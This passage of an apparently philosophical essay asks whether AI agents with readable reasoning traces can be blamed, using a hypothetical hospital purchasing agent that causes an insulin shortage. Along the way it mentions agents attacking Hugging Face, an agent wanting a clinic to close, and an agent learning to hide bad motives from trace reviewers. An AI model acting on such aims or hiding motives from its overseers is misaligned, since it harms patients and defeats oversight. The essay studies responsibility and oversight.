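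Ward and colleagues reply that their definition suits a system better the more closely the system resembles a rational agent, and that GPT-4 was arguably close enough. The C-4 example makes this look optimistic. A more modest reply is that the group only needs the agent's preferences about price, shortage and closure to stay the same over a few hundred runs, which it can check by rewording the records. If the agent's choice depends on the wording, the group should not attribute a settled intention to it. If the result holds across many rewordings, the group has learned something useful about the agent, even if the agent behaves inconsistently elsewhere.

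Another objection is that talk of intention may be only a convenient way to predict behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this method the intentional stance. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. We do this with chess programs as well as people. Dennett still considered beliefs and desires real, because he held that a system we can predict reliably and in detail this way thereby has them.

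The stance is difficult to apply to a language model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares language models with animals. We know roughly what a dog wants, so we can infer what it believes from its behaviour around unattended food. With a language model we often know neither what it wants nor what it believes, and many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. A chatbot does little but talk, so if it contradicts itself, it is unclear which statement reflects its real view. An agent that buys things or edits files provides more evidence because we can compare its words with its actions.

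The computer scientist Murray Shanahan warned in 2022 against describing language models with words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends". Ward and colleagues answer that a definition anyone can test by observing behaviour gives such words a precise meaning without making claims about a mind. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* similarly treats motives as simple factors that help explain what a model does in many situations.

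This answer is useful for predicting what a system will do, but less useful for deciding whether to blame it. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition could apply to any system that adapts to changes, which would include a thermostat. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a system can be blamed for what it aims at.

### Does intention make an act wrong?

Philosophers disagree about what would follow even if we could be sure that the agent intended the shortage. According to the doctrine of double effect, causing harm as a side effect of doing good can be permissible if the good outweighs the harm, but causing the same harm as an end or as a means is not.

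In the example so far, a small saving could hardly justify leaving patients without insulin, so the order is wrong whatever the agent intended. The dispute matters when the order does more good. Suppose the money saved will buy insulin for three clinics that have none, and the small clinic's patients can collect theirs from a nearby hospital. One agent places the order so that it can supply the three clinics, and regrets the inconvenience. Another places the same order because it wants the small clinic to run out and close. Under the doctrine of double effect, only the first agent acted permissibly.

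T. M. Scanlon rejects this conclusion in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He argues that whether an act is permissible usually depends on the considerations for and against it, not on which of them moved the agent. Judith Jarvis Thomson had made a similar point about a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a military target near civilians. It would be very odd to tell him that the answer depends on his aim. He needs to know how many people would die and what the raid would achieve. For Scanlon, intention matters mainly to the meaning of an act, which is what the act reveals about the agent's attitude to other people, and blame is a response to that meaning. On this view, both purchasing agents would have placed a permissible order, but we would have good reason to blame the second, if it is the kind of thing we can blame.

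Defenders of double effect can cite the loop version of the trolley problem. As Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note, people typically find it less permissible to pull the lever when hitting the man is what saves the five, although the number of deaths is the same. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues have built a model of moral judgment on this basis and tested it against people's responses to many dilemmas. But this is evidence about how people judge, and they could be mistaken. An opponent can also explain the judgment without appealing to intention, because on the loop the man's body must stop the trolley for the five to survive, whatever the person at the lever intends.

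Scanlon's view separates two decisions the hospital group has to make. The group can decide whether the order should stand by looking at the prices, the stock figures and the effects on patients, without asking why the agent placed it. But to decide whether the agent should place another order, the group needs to know what the agent was trying to do, because an agent that aims to close the clinic may use impermissible means when it finds no permissible ones.

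## Can an artificial agent be morally responsible, however clear its reasoning?

Suppose the purchasing agent's trace is perfectly faithful, omits nothing that mattered to the order, and shows that the agent foresaw the shortage, wanted it, and chose the unreliable supplier to bring it about. The hospital group would then know why the agent placed the order, but someone could still say that blaming the agent makes no more sense than blaming a burst pipe. Philosophers give several reasons for this view, and the trace matters much more to some of these reasons than to others.

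### Does the agent mean anything by what it writes?

Keshet argues that no language model of the present kind can be responsible:

1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency, the ability to take on commitments and answer for them.
2. Commitment-bearing agency requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that responsibility requires.
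4. Language models lack both intrinsic intentionality and that capacity.
5. Language models are therefore not morally responsible.

Intentionality here means being about something, not intending something. Someone who thinks "There is a dog in the yard" has a thought about a dog, and is mistaken if there isn't one. A thermometer showing 22°C seems to be about something only because people read it that way. If it shows the wrong temperature, it has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake. Keshet calls the thought's intentionality intrinsic and the thermometer's derived, and thinks language models have only the derived kind.

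If he is right, a faithful trace reliably indicates what is going on in the agent, as a thermometer indicates temperature. But an agent whose trace read "The clinic will run out on the 12th" would not have thought anything about the clinic.

Much of the support for premise 4 comes from how developers build these models. Keshet writes that a model learns to predict the next piece of human text, that its training rewards statistical regularity rather than truth, and that random sampling plays no part until the model is in use. This account leaves out the stage at which developers sample attempts from a reasoning model and reward those with correct results. When the task is to write a program, the reward can depend on whether the program works. This weakens the claim that training has nothing to do with truth. It doesn't prove that the model means anything, since a factory can also check a thermometer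 against real temperatures without the thermometer meaning anything by its readings.

Keshet applies the same argument to written reasoning. A model may produce several explanations and pick the most frequent one, but he denies that it understands them as competing reasons or endorses the one it picks. This method does seem unlike deliberation, but it is also unlike what sometimes happens within a single trace. DeepSeek-R1, for example, seemed about to give the Python 2 answer until it wrote that the question was about Python 3. Keshet would presumably say that this step was statistical too.

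### Is sampling a kind of choice?

Keshet argues that random variation between runs is not choice, because randomness doesn't make the system the author of the result. But the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders count artificial agents as free partly because such agents are not deterministic. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, replies that a person who rolls a die to decide whether to hurt someone is responsible because they chose to obey the die, whereas a machine's designers made that choice for it.

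This seems right, but any responsiveness to reasons would have to lie in the probabilities that the model computes before the random draw.

Compatibilism is the view that people can be free even if earlier causes determine everything they do. In an appendix, Keshet says his account is consistent with this view, provided that the agent responds to reasons and can regard its actions as its own. He then denies that models respond to reasons, because statistical correlations govern what they do. But a model could respond to reasons even if statistical correlations govern what it does. Similarly, a nurse fetches insulin because a patient needs it, even though a complete account of her brain would mention only cells and chemicals.

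Keshet can answer that the patient's need means something to the nurse, whereas the clinic's need means nothing to the model. His argument then depends on intrinsic intentionality, for which he gives no test. He allows that it may be physical, but denies that we can establish it by successfully predicting a system's behavior when we treat it as if it had beliefs, or by showing that its states play the same causal roles as a person's. His remaining claim, that there is no evidence of understanding in these models, is a reason to doubt that they are responsible but doesn't show that they aren't.

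Whether a model can regard its actions as its own is easier to investigate. Keshet imagines a model that says people ought to keep promises, later justifies breaking them, and has no capacity to reconcile the two. People can be inconsistent too. In the experiment with the trick questionnaire, many argued for the opposite of moral opinions they had just given. The important question is therefore whether the model can repair the conflict. The hospital group could apply Brandom's commitment test by showing the agent both conflicting statements and checking whether it withdraws one and orders differently afterwards. A faithful trace would help by showing whether the agent's earlier promise affected its later order.

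### Does responsibility require feeling?

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that machines can't be moral agents because they feel nothing. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary physical duplicate of a person that has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and betray its friends as people do, without any empathy or guilt. Véliz thinks algorithms are moral zombies of a limited sort, since they match us in only some of the things we do. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

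1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Only a being that values things can act for moral reasons.
3. Only a being that can feel can value things.
4. Algorithms can't feel.
5. Algorithms are therefore not moral agents.

She imagines a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. The robot is following an instruction, and the person's aching arms give it no reason to help, because it has no desires and no idea what aching arms feel like. Its so-called values are items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight.

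A perfectly faithful trace would let the hospital group read that list and see exactly how much weight the agent gave "patients without insulin" against a 12% saving. On this view, the group would still find nothing that the agent cared about.

Some of Véliz's supporting claims no longer hold up well. She wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that algorithms can't assess the objectives people set for them. People now argue with language models every day and sometimes get them to change their answers, and at least one agent refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. But a moral zombie could do all of that, so her main argument still holds.

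The claim that nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having felt it is more doubtful. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain. If one of them broke a friend's arm for fun, most of us would still blame that person. Véliz could reply that such people have known fear or grief, and that these are similar enough to pain. That reply still excludes a machine that feels nothing. But it also makes the requirement much less specific, which makes it harder to see why an agent must have suffered to understand that a shortage harms patients, rather than to be moved by that harm.

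In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) also argues that consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency, because we competently judge whether others are moral agents without knowing whether they are conscious. One objection is that we do know other people are conscious, so Gudmunsen restricts the argument to non-humans. This restriction doesn't seem to answer a second objection, that a condition can be real even if we can't check it. People recognised gold long before they knew about atomic numbers, but a metal with the wrong atomic number was never gold. Similarly, people could confidently call a machine a moral agent and be wrong.

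In the thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) also denies that moral agency requires consciousness, but thinks that a moral agent without consciousness could not play certain roles in the moral community. If so, the hospital group could perhaps be right to blame such an agent and still have good reason not to give it a nurse's job.

### Could anyone punish it?

Sparrow accepts that the autonomous aircraft in his example acted for reasons, but argues that it isn't responsible, because it can't suffer and so can't be punished. A faithful trace of its reasoning would therefore confirm that it acted for reasons, but wouldn't affect his conclusion.

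Courtenage replies that we punish companies, although companies have no conscious experience. Customers who boycott a firm for pumping sewage into a river express their anger in a form the firm can react to. This is a good reason to think that punishment can work without suffering. It is less clear that companies are a true counterexample, since fines and boycotts also hurt their owners and employees, while the purchasing agent has nobody inside it who would feel the loss of a contract.

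It may be better to question the link between responsibility and punishment. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, reviews several accounts of what blame does, some of which don't make punishment central. On one account, to blame someone is to protest against the moral claim implicit in what they did, and to seek acknowledgement from them or from the wider community. The nurse could publicly reject the idea that a 12% saving matters more than her patients, even if the agent never suffered for acting on it.

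But we don't protest against a flood, because a flood doesn't express a claim about what matters. To protest against the agent's order, the nurse has to suppose that the order did express such a claim, and Keshet denies that it did. If he is wrong, a faithful trace would be very useful, because it would show what the agent had treated as more important than the patients. Sparrow's argument would then be a reason not to punish the agent, but it wouldn't show that all blame is misplaced.

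### Who would make amends?

*Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, a 2026 forum post, observes that until recently anything that could reason in words could also be held to account for its reasoning, so nobody had to ask whether something could reason without being accountable. A commenter replies that language models do, because they can't make amends or bear penalties, nobody can rely on their testimony, and they have "no ongoing existence as a coherent thing." The commenter compares a model to someone who has been unfit for legal proceedings since birth. The post's author agrees, but asks why researchers constantly write about what models "want" and "know". The commenter thinks these words are useful metaphors, like the legs of a table.

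A perfectly faithful trace would make the agent's testimony reliable, which would answer that part of the objection. But it would not enable the agent to pay a fine or return the next day to apologise.

But someone can deserve blame even if they can never make amends. Suppose a man poisons his neighbour and falls into a permanent coma an hour later. He will never apologise, and no court can try him, but he was still to blame for the poisoning. Similarly, an agent that stops existing when its run ends might have deserved blame, even though blaming it afterwards would achieve very little.

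The lasting subject could also be identified in more than one way. In *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?*, the blogger timfduffy leans towards the particular instance of a model that made the decision, since models have little or no memory between conversations and can behave differently in each. The blogger compares blaming one instance for what another did to blaming a person for the acts of a counterpart in a parallel universe that branched off long ago. On this view, roughly 700 separate agents attacked Hugging Face, and no later conversation with the same model would be with any of them.

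The weights are another candidate. They last for months or years and carry the dispositions that produced the order, but thousands of unrelated conversations use the same weights. A third candidate is the deployed agent, meaning the model with its permissions and its file of past orders. This seems closest to what the nurse has in mind when she complains. If next week's run reads about the shortage, sends the clinic emergency stock and checks deliveries more carefully, something has at least carried out the practical part of making amends. But this continuity depends on the file, which an administrator can delete.

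### Would it need values of its own?

Gudmunsen argues in a thesis that artificial agents could in principle be moral agents if they were intentional systems, responded adequately to moral reasons and were autonomous. Many artificial systems already meet the first condition, according to Gudmunsen, who defines intentionality by the functions a system's states perform. Gudmunsen argues that a machine could also be built to respond to moral reasons, but that it is difficult for a machine to do this adequately and also be autonomous.

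Suppose the hospital group tells its agent to put patients before savings, and the agent does so. It is responding to a moral reason, but only because someone else told it the reason was important. Gudmunsen thinks a system that relies on others' moral judgment in this way is not responsible for what it does. Systems that get their values from their designers face a similar problem, although the thesis allows that some special kinds of design might produce autonomy.

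A faithful trace would reveal some of this dependence. If the agent renews because "the instructions say patients come first", the group can see that it deferred. But if developers have trained a preference for patients into the weights, the trace may include only the judgment that patients matter more. That trace would be faithful, because the preference did produce the agent's order, but the group couldn't tell from it where the preference came from.

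Gudmunsen's solution is to let artificial organisms evolve moral capacities, much as humans did. This is the most speculative part of the thesis, and it isn't obvious why evolution would make a system's values more its own, since someone has to build the artificial environment and decide what survives in it. Training also leaves much of a language model's behaviour unplanned, so if unplanned values are enough for autonomy, some models may already have it. Otherwise, evolved organisms might lack it too.

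Semler is more sceptical about present systems, arguing that they have only minimal moral competence and that they can't act intentionally because they have no mental states. If so, a trace might faithfully record the process behind the purchasing agent's order, but there would be no intention for it to record.

### What companies show

Many people already accept that some agents other than human beings, such as companies, can be responsible. If a chemical company poisons a river, we blame the company, and we may still blame it after every director has left. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that some organised groups can bear responsibility over and above that of their members, and that recognising this can prevent responsibility gaps.

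List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, extends the comparison to machines. He counts something as an intentional agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. He argues that companies really are such agents because we can't explain their behaviour well without treating them as agents. If a good explanation requires something, he reasons, we have provisional grounds for thinking it is real. The same reasoning applies to a machine whose behaviour we can explain only in terms of its aims.

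This makes a machine an agent, but not yet a responsible one. List says moral agency requires more, and tentatively concludes that artificial systems might meet those requirements under certain conditions. He also wants regulators to allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if developers have engineered them to be moral agents or someone has agreed to take on liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to him, objects that the requirement to build moral machines is too onerous.

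If the comparison holds, a faithful trace would be like the minutes of a board meeting, which can show that the board knew the waste would poison the river and dumped it to save money. The trace might be better evidence, since directors can keep their real motives out of the minutes.

Courtenage argues that machines, unlike companies, fail a condition of moral responsibility. On his account, a responsible agent must control its actions, aim at them, and know what harm they will do. A company can meet these conditions through its voting rules, plans and policies. A machine seems able to meet them through its programs and stored information, but he thinks it fails the condition of control because design works like covert manipulation.

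Like Frankfurt, Courtenage accepts that someone whose options are secretly limited can still be responsible. But suppose a manipulator plants in a man the wish to hurt someone, so that he can't conceive of wanting anything else. The man does exactly what he wants, but he is not to blame. On this view, a machine is always like that man, because its designers set both its goal and its way of choosing. A company is different because its members have wills that nobody designed, and they can bring new values into its decisions.

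A faithful trace would not reveal manipulation of this kind. Yusuf could report his reasoning with complete accuracy and mention only his wish to hurt Zoe. To excuse him, we would have to look at how he acquired that wish.

The argument fits a language model less well than the face recognition software Courtenage discusses. He says a design must assure its makers that the machine will pursue their goal, and the developers of language models lack that assurance. OpenAI, for example, didn't want its agents to attack Hugging Face. Courtenage concedes that a machine might be responsible if its design were weak enough, as with a robot told only to make people happy and left to learn how. He doesn't say how weak the design would have to be.

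Unpredictability alone doesn't make a model morally responsible. If a hypnotist tries to make someone rob a bank and the person robs a post office instead, the hypnotist's failure doesn't put the robber in control. Designers' weak control over a machine removes one reason to excuse it, but to be responsible, the machine must still respond to reasons in a way that is its own.

The comparison with companies is also open to question, because a company might not be responsible if no person in it were. According to Courtenage, the philosopher Stephanie Collins accepts that companies can be responsible, but only because their human members can be aware that they will do wrong. If a company's responsibility depends on its members in this way, we can infer very little from it about a system with no human members.

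### Holding a machine responsible because it works

So far, the question has been whether the agent deserves blame for what it did, which philosophers call basic desert. Forward-looking accounts instead justify holding someone responsible by the good effects of doing so. Daniel Dennett, for example, argues that the threat of punishment keeps reasonably rational people from doing wrong. Others, including Victoria McGeer, say that blame and praise make people more sensitive to moral reasons.

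On an account like this, the hospital group can partly test whether to hold the purchasing agent responsible. It could run the agent with a notice saying that the nurse will hold it responsible for any shortage, and see whether it renews the old contract more often when the clinic is low on insulin. It would also need runs with a plain reminder to check the stock, because if the reminder works just as well, the talk of responsibility has added nothing.

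timfduffy expects that it would add something. The blogger argues that language models can take reasons into account, that they have about as much free will as people, and that treating them as moral agents would make them act more consistently on their values. Whether models have the kind of consciousness that desert might require is left open. The blogger recommends telling models that they are moral agents, but not rewarding or punishing them, on the ground that incentives work only while people control the models. It is better to have models that want to be good.

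The blogger's claim that an argument's strength determines whether it persuades a model is too generous. It must be true some of the time, but the experiments with planted hints show that a bare statement of someone's opinion can also change a model's answer. A perfectly faithful trace would help separate these cases by showing whether the agent changed its order because of the patients' need or because the nurse sounded angry.

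Treating something as responsible is also different from its being responsible. Parents often blame a toddler slightly more than he deserves, hoping that he will become more responsible. Good results would give the hospital group a reason to talk to its agent in the same way, but they would not prove that the agent was to blame for the shortage.

Gogoshin identifies two main purposes of holding people responsible. One is to encourage responsible behaviour and so prevent harm. The other is to get people to meet the duties their wrongdoing creates, such as apologising and repairing the damage. Gogoshin assumes that AI systems can't deserve blame, but thinks we can achieve most of what matters without blaming anyone.

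The main example comes from the philosopher Bruce Waller. He says that in its early years, Toyota blamed and fired workers for mistakes on the assembly line. The workers hid problems until they became serious, and the cars were poor. Toyota later treated each reported mistake as useful information about the whole process, and quality rose dramatically. Waller says errors in air traffic control also fell sharply after a similar change.

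A faithful trace is more useful in practice under this view than under any of the others. If the trace shows that the agent relied on a mistyped stock figure, the group can correct the figure and look for others like it. If it shows that the agent wanted the clinic closed, the group can withdraw the agent and find out why it favoured closure, without first settling whether the agent has a will. The agent might also conceal its motives, much as the workers concealed things. If developers penalised it whenever its trace revealed a bad motive, it might reveal fewer of them without giving fewer bad orders.

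The examples are weaker evidence for machines than for people. Toyota's workers hid mistakes because they were afraid of losing their jobs, and stopped hiding them once that fear was gone. An artificial agent may have no such fear to remove. Gogoshin also claims that blame would have no effect on AI systems, since they can't legitimately be held responsible. That doesn't follow, because blame can change behaviour even when it is unfair. The hospital group could test whether blame changes a language model's behaviour.

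### One kind of responsibility without another

Some philosophers avoid a single answer. According to Gogoshin's summary, Tigard holds that our practices of responsibility are diverse and flexible enough to include machines in some ways, so machines create no responsibility gap. Someone with this kind of view could accept that the nurse may demand the agent's reasons and insist on changes, but deny that it makes sense to resent the agent. It is hard to say why this is responsibility and not just supervision, since we also correct dogs and small children and don't normally say that this makes them responsible.

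Floridi and Sanders draw a different distinction. Courtenage reports their view that a machine can be the source of an action open to moral judgment but cannot rightly be blamed for it. Semler similarly distinguishes agents that can act wrongly from those that are also responsible for it. The order that emptied the clinic's fridge could then be wrong even if the agent that placed it is not to blame.

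*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues, more radically, that having a position in our moral practices means being given one by people as they keep track of one another's claims and commitments. It concludes that both sides are wrong to look for that position in a machine's capacities. On this view, a faithful trace would matter only if people let its contents count for or against the agent.

If responsibility depends on a society's practice of blame, it could vary between societies, but it is then hard to explain how a society could be mistaken about who is responsible. Medieval courts in Europe sometimes tried pigs for killing children. These courts included pigs in a practice of blame, and most of us think they were wrong to do so because of what pigs are like. If that explanation is right, an agent's capacities matter to whether it can be responsible.

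The table shows how these positions apply to artificial agents like the purchasing agent. Most of the writers don't use the terms attributability, answerability and accountability, so several entries are inferences from what they do say.

| Position | Does the action express the agent's own aims or values? (attributability) | Can others fittingly ask for its reasons? (answerability) | Can others fittingly blame or sanction it, or ask it to make amends? (accountability) |
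| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keshet | No | No | No |
| Véliz | No, it has no values | No, nothing is a reason for it | No |
| Sparrow | Perhaps, since his aircraft has reasons | Perhaps | No, it can't suffer |
| Commenter on *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* | Not discussed | No, its testimony is unreliable | No, it can't make amends |
| Gudmunsen | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |
| Semler | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |
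| List | Possible | Possible, if it is a moral agent | Possible, if it is a moral agent |
| Courtenage | No, unless its design is weak | No, unless its design is weak | No, unless its design is weak |
| Floridi and Sanders | Yes, as the source of the action | Not discussed | No |
| timfduffy | Yes | Yes | Blame, but not punishment |
| Gogoshin | No | No, but people involved could answer | No |
| *Asymmetric Communication* | Depends on the standing people give it | Depends on the standing people give it | Depends on the standing people give it |

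## What does visible reasoning change for the people behind the system?

Several people contributed to the shortage, whether or not the purchasing agent can be responsible for it. A developer built and tested the agent, the hospital group let it place orders, and a member of staff may have approved this one. After an accident, people in these positions often say that they couldn't have known what the machine would do, and the responsibility gap depends largely on that excuse. A readable trace weakens the excuse if it shows someone who can stop the machine what it is about to do.

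### A warning that nobody opened

Suppose Priya, a purchasing officer, has to approve each of the agent's orders. Her screen shows the supplier, the price and a summary, "Switch insulin supplier, saves 12%", with a link to the trace. Halfway down the trace, the agent has written that the clinic's insulin will run out on the 12th and that the new supplier won't deliver until the 15th. Priya approves the order without opening the link, and the clinic runs out.

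Without the trace, her ignorance would have been a good excuse, because the screen showed nothing about the clinic's stock. With it, she is more like a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading its warnings. Whether she is to blame depends on whether she should have opened the link. If the trace was a page long and the group had told her to read it for every medicine order, she is probably to blame. If her training covered only prices and nobody had explained what the link was for, the person who trained her is more to blame. And if her software let her approve orders but not reject or delay them, reading the warning might have made little difference.

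If Priya opens the trace, sees the dates and approves the order anyway, she can no longer claim ignorance. Staff might therefore feel safer leaving traces unopened, but avoiding a warning in order to deny knowing about it later is already blameworthy.

If Priya had read the trace and found no warning in it, she would have some excuse. That excuse would be weaker if she knew that traces often omit things that influenced the agent. A developer who had measured how often this happens and didn't tell the hospital group would share the blame for her false confidence.

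Developers can also learn things from traces that no single operator could. Priya sees one order at a time, whereas the developer may have thousands of traces from testing. If the agent had written in 300 of them that a shortage was acceptable when it saved money, the developer could have found the pattern with a simple search. If the developer showed customers only a summary of each trace, and the summary left out the two dates, the developer had the warning in its records but Priya could not have seen it. The nurse saw neither the trace nor the summary, and learned about the new supplier when the insulin ran out.

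### Reasons owed to the people affected

In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) gives two arguments for making automated decisions explainable, one of which concerns the person who decides. Aristotle includes the instrument a person is using among the things they can be ignorant of when they act. If a judge keeps someone in prison longer because of a program's recommendation that she can't explain, she doesn't know her instrument well enough and, in a sense, doesn't know what she is doing.

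The other argument concerns the prisoner. Coeckelbergh points out that people are responsible to someone as well as for something, and that those affected by a decision may demand reasons for it, or have others do so for them if they can't. So the judge also fails the prisoner if she can't tell him why he is staying in prison.

Coeckelbergh assumes that machines can't be responsible because they lack freedom and awareness, so the people who develop and use them owe an explanation to those affected. The machine's own explanation is useful only as material for theirs. On this view, forwarding the agent's trace to the nurse would not have fulfilled the hospital group's duty. Someone has to work out what she needs to know and then answer her questions about it. She probably needs to know why nobody compared the two dates. Coeckelbergh does not require a complete account, since people don't give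 one another complete accounts either. He recommends asking those affected what they want explained.

Much of this argument holds even if he is wrong about machines. Even if the agent could answer for its order, the nurse could still reasonably ask the group why it gave an agent control over insulin. The group can answer that from its own knowledge, but it can explain the agent's choice of supplier only as well as the trace and any reruns allow. Coeckelbergh accepts that in some areas, such as high-frequency trading, decisions may come too fast for anyone to answer for them, and says society should reflect on whether to automate those areas so heavily.

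### Approving a recommendation without its reasons

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, focus on how a person accepts or rejects a machine's recommendation. They want a person to make the final decision in most serious cases, because responsibility is otherwise hard to assign to any of the many people who built, sold and installed the system. But they argue that a person who approves a recommendation without knowing the reasons for it may not be responsible either.

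Baum and colleagues give the example of Herbert, a personnel manager who rejects a Black applicant called April because a hiring system recommends it. The system is biased against Black women, but a watchdog has accredited it and Herbert has good grounds to trust it. He knows that he is rejecting April but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her, so they conclude that he is not responsible for the discrimination. If the system had reported that it relied on her college, hobbies and postcode, he might have recognised a historically Black college and become suspicious.

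They then suppose that Herbert disagrees with the system. He has read the applications and put April in his top three, but the system leaves her out of its own. She has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, a foreign language and a period of work abroad. These are good but not conclusive reasons to keep considering her. The system may be biased, or its choice may reflect a pattern of people with this combination of strengths soon leaving for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so his decision will be arbitrary whether he follows the system or overrules it.

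Baum and colleagues present this as a dilemma. If Herbert and the system agree, the recommendation is pointless. If they disagree and his own reasons are inconclusive, an unexplained recommendation leaves him unable to tell what he would really be doing by following it. If the system gave its reasons, he could find out whether they disagree about a fact, such as how much experience April has, or about how a fact bears on the decision.

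The kind of explanation matters too. In another version, April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. Herbert could learn that the system would have recommended April without the bribe, but he still wouldn't know whether it counted the bribe against her or only stopped counting Yale in her favour. He might accept one of these judgments and reject the other, and a written trace could show which one the system had made.

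Both sides of the dilemma seem overstated. A recommendation that matches Herbert's judgment can still be useful, as a second doctor's opinion is, provided the system doesn't tend to make the same mistakes he does. Herbert also knows that such systems can have hidden biases. If he follows a recommendation he disagrees with, without even asking a colleague to read April's application, he knowingly risks wronging her. We could blame him for that, even though he did not knowingly discriminate.

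The argument still supports showing approvers the system's reasons, as long as they are the real ones. Baum and colleagues require an explanation to cite information that contributed to the recommendation, and a trace might not. Suppose the biased system writes that April has too little management experience. Herbert would think he had found the source of the disagreement and might reject her with a clear conscience. He would have a better excuse than before, but April might have been better off if the system had given no reason and left him in doubt.

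### Owing an answer without being to blame

Herbert judges one applicant at a time, but an agent can take dozens of small actions an hour. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that approving every action would defeat the purpose of using an agent, and that most of the overseer's work should come before and after the agent acts. Beforehand, the overseer sets out the agent's purposes and limits, what it should take into account, and when it must call a person. Afterwards, the overseer checks the agent's actions against these instructions and revises the instructions.

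Their example is the head of a research group whose agent answers her mail and declines meetings for her. Each refusal is reasonable, since the slot is taken or the topic is minor. But over a week, most refusals go to students asking for supervision, a pattern she would never have approved. She can see the pattern only by looking at many decisions together.

She owes an answer when a student complains, but she is not yet to blame. She might justify the refusals by showing that they were right. Or she might offer an excuse, admitting that her instructions should have protected the students but arguing that she could not reasonably have foreseen the gap in them. She is open to blame only if she can do neither.

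Baum and colleagues also hold that the overseer owes an answer even if she did everything her role required. This resembles strict liability in law, which doesn't depend on fault. Shoemaker thinks people are not answerable for a harm if they had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. The reply is that the overseer had that opportunity earlier, when she could take precautions against harms of that kind.

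A duty to answer for the shortage regardless of fault would help the nurse, even if, as a sceptic might say, it is only a duty to report. She would not have to prove that someone was careless before getting an explanation.

The account also helps separate the manager's failures from the provider's in the clinic's case. If the manager who wrote the agent's instructions was supposed to check its traces every month and neglected to, the failure is the manager's. If the software kept no record that a person could use, the failure is the provider's. Both may owe the nurse a full answer because, in the paper's words, "responsibility is not a pie", and one party's share does not shrink when another's is found. The paper limits its account to a single human overseer, so the account fits the manager better than the hospital group as a whole.

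### Blame that lands in the wrong place

Explanations might also lead people to blame the wrong target. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) starts from Scanlon's idea that blame is a response to the reasons someone acted on. A machine that gives reasons for its decisions may therefore look like something we can blame. It may also seem more capable and deliberate than a silent one, and both impressions tend to increase blame. People might then pay less attention to its developers.

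Lima and colleagues have a similar worry about people subject to the decisions. If a lender's program tells an applicant she was short of collateral, the refusal can look like something she could have prevented, even if she has none to offer. Developers decide what an explanation contains, so they can draw attention to the machine or the applicant and away from themselves. Lima and colleagues inferred these effects from earlier research and did not test whether adding an explanation shifts blame.

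Blaming the purchasing agent does not make its developer any less blameworthy. But public attention is limited, so the developer may still escape scrutiny while people discuss what the agent wrote.

Lima and colleagues propose keeping records of the human decisions too, from the first plan for a system to the last audit. For the hospital group, these records would show who put the agent in charge of insulin and who set its budget, information that might never appear in the trace. They also prefer systems simple enough for people to follow directly over systems that generate explanations afterwards, though such simplicity is hard to achieve with language models. They call for binding regulation because they doubt that developers will voluntarily accept enough responsibility.

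Blame can also fall on whoever was closest to the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The person had limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators couldn't read the water level directly, so they relied on the level in a different tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, though managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe.

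More information does not always help. When Air France Flight 447 stalled over the Atlantic in 2009, its nose rose so steeply that the computer rejected the sensor readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the computer accepted the readings again and the warning restarted. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion.

Elish contrasts these cases with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its screen wrongly indicated that it had not delivered a dose, so technicians repeated the treatment. Blame fell on the manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain, and that months of inquiries passed before the public heard of it.

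A trace could move an operator from the technicians' position towards that of the staff at Three Mile Island. Priya could otherwise say that nothing had warned her, but a trace lets the developer point to a sentence halfway down a long document and say that she should have seen it, even though it gives her no more control over the agent.

Operators can still deserve blame. If Priya had a one-page trace, ten minutes to read it and a button to reject the order, it would be fair to blame her. A trace can also protect an operator, for example by showing that the agent had worked out both dates and the summary left them out. To judge her fairly, an investigator needs the trace and a record of what her screen showed and how much time she had.

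### Could anyone read it all?

Lotz and Wenzel (2026) write in *Research with AI Agents* that reasoning traces are usually too long for people to review, and that only people who can check a result can bear responsibility for it. They give no figures for length, but METR's investigators had the same trouble with the transcripts from the attack on Hugging Face.

As a hypothetical example, if each trace runs to 12,000 words and Priya reads 250 words a minute, she needs 48 minutes for each order. To check 40 orders, she would have to read for 32 hours a day. Nobody could fairly blame her for not reading every trace, though we could blame her for ticking a box to say that she had. The group could have worked out that the job was impossible before giving it to her.

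Suppose that 20 of the year's 10,000 orders have a serious warning in their traces. A group that lets its staff skip reading every trace should expect to miss 20 warnings a year, so that policy deserves more scrutiny than any single approval. Skipping any one trace seems reasonable, because the chance that it contains a warning is only 0.2%.

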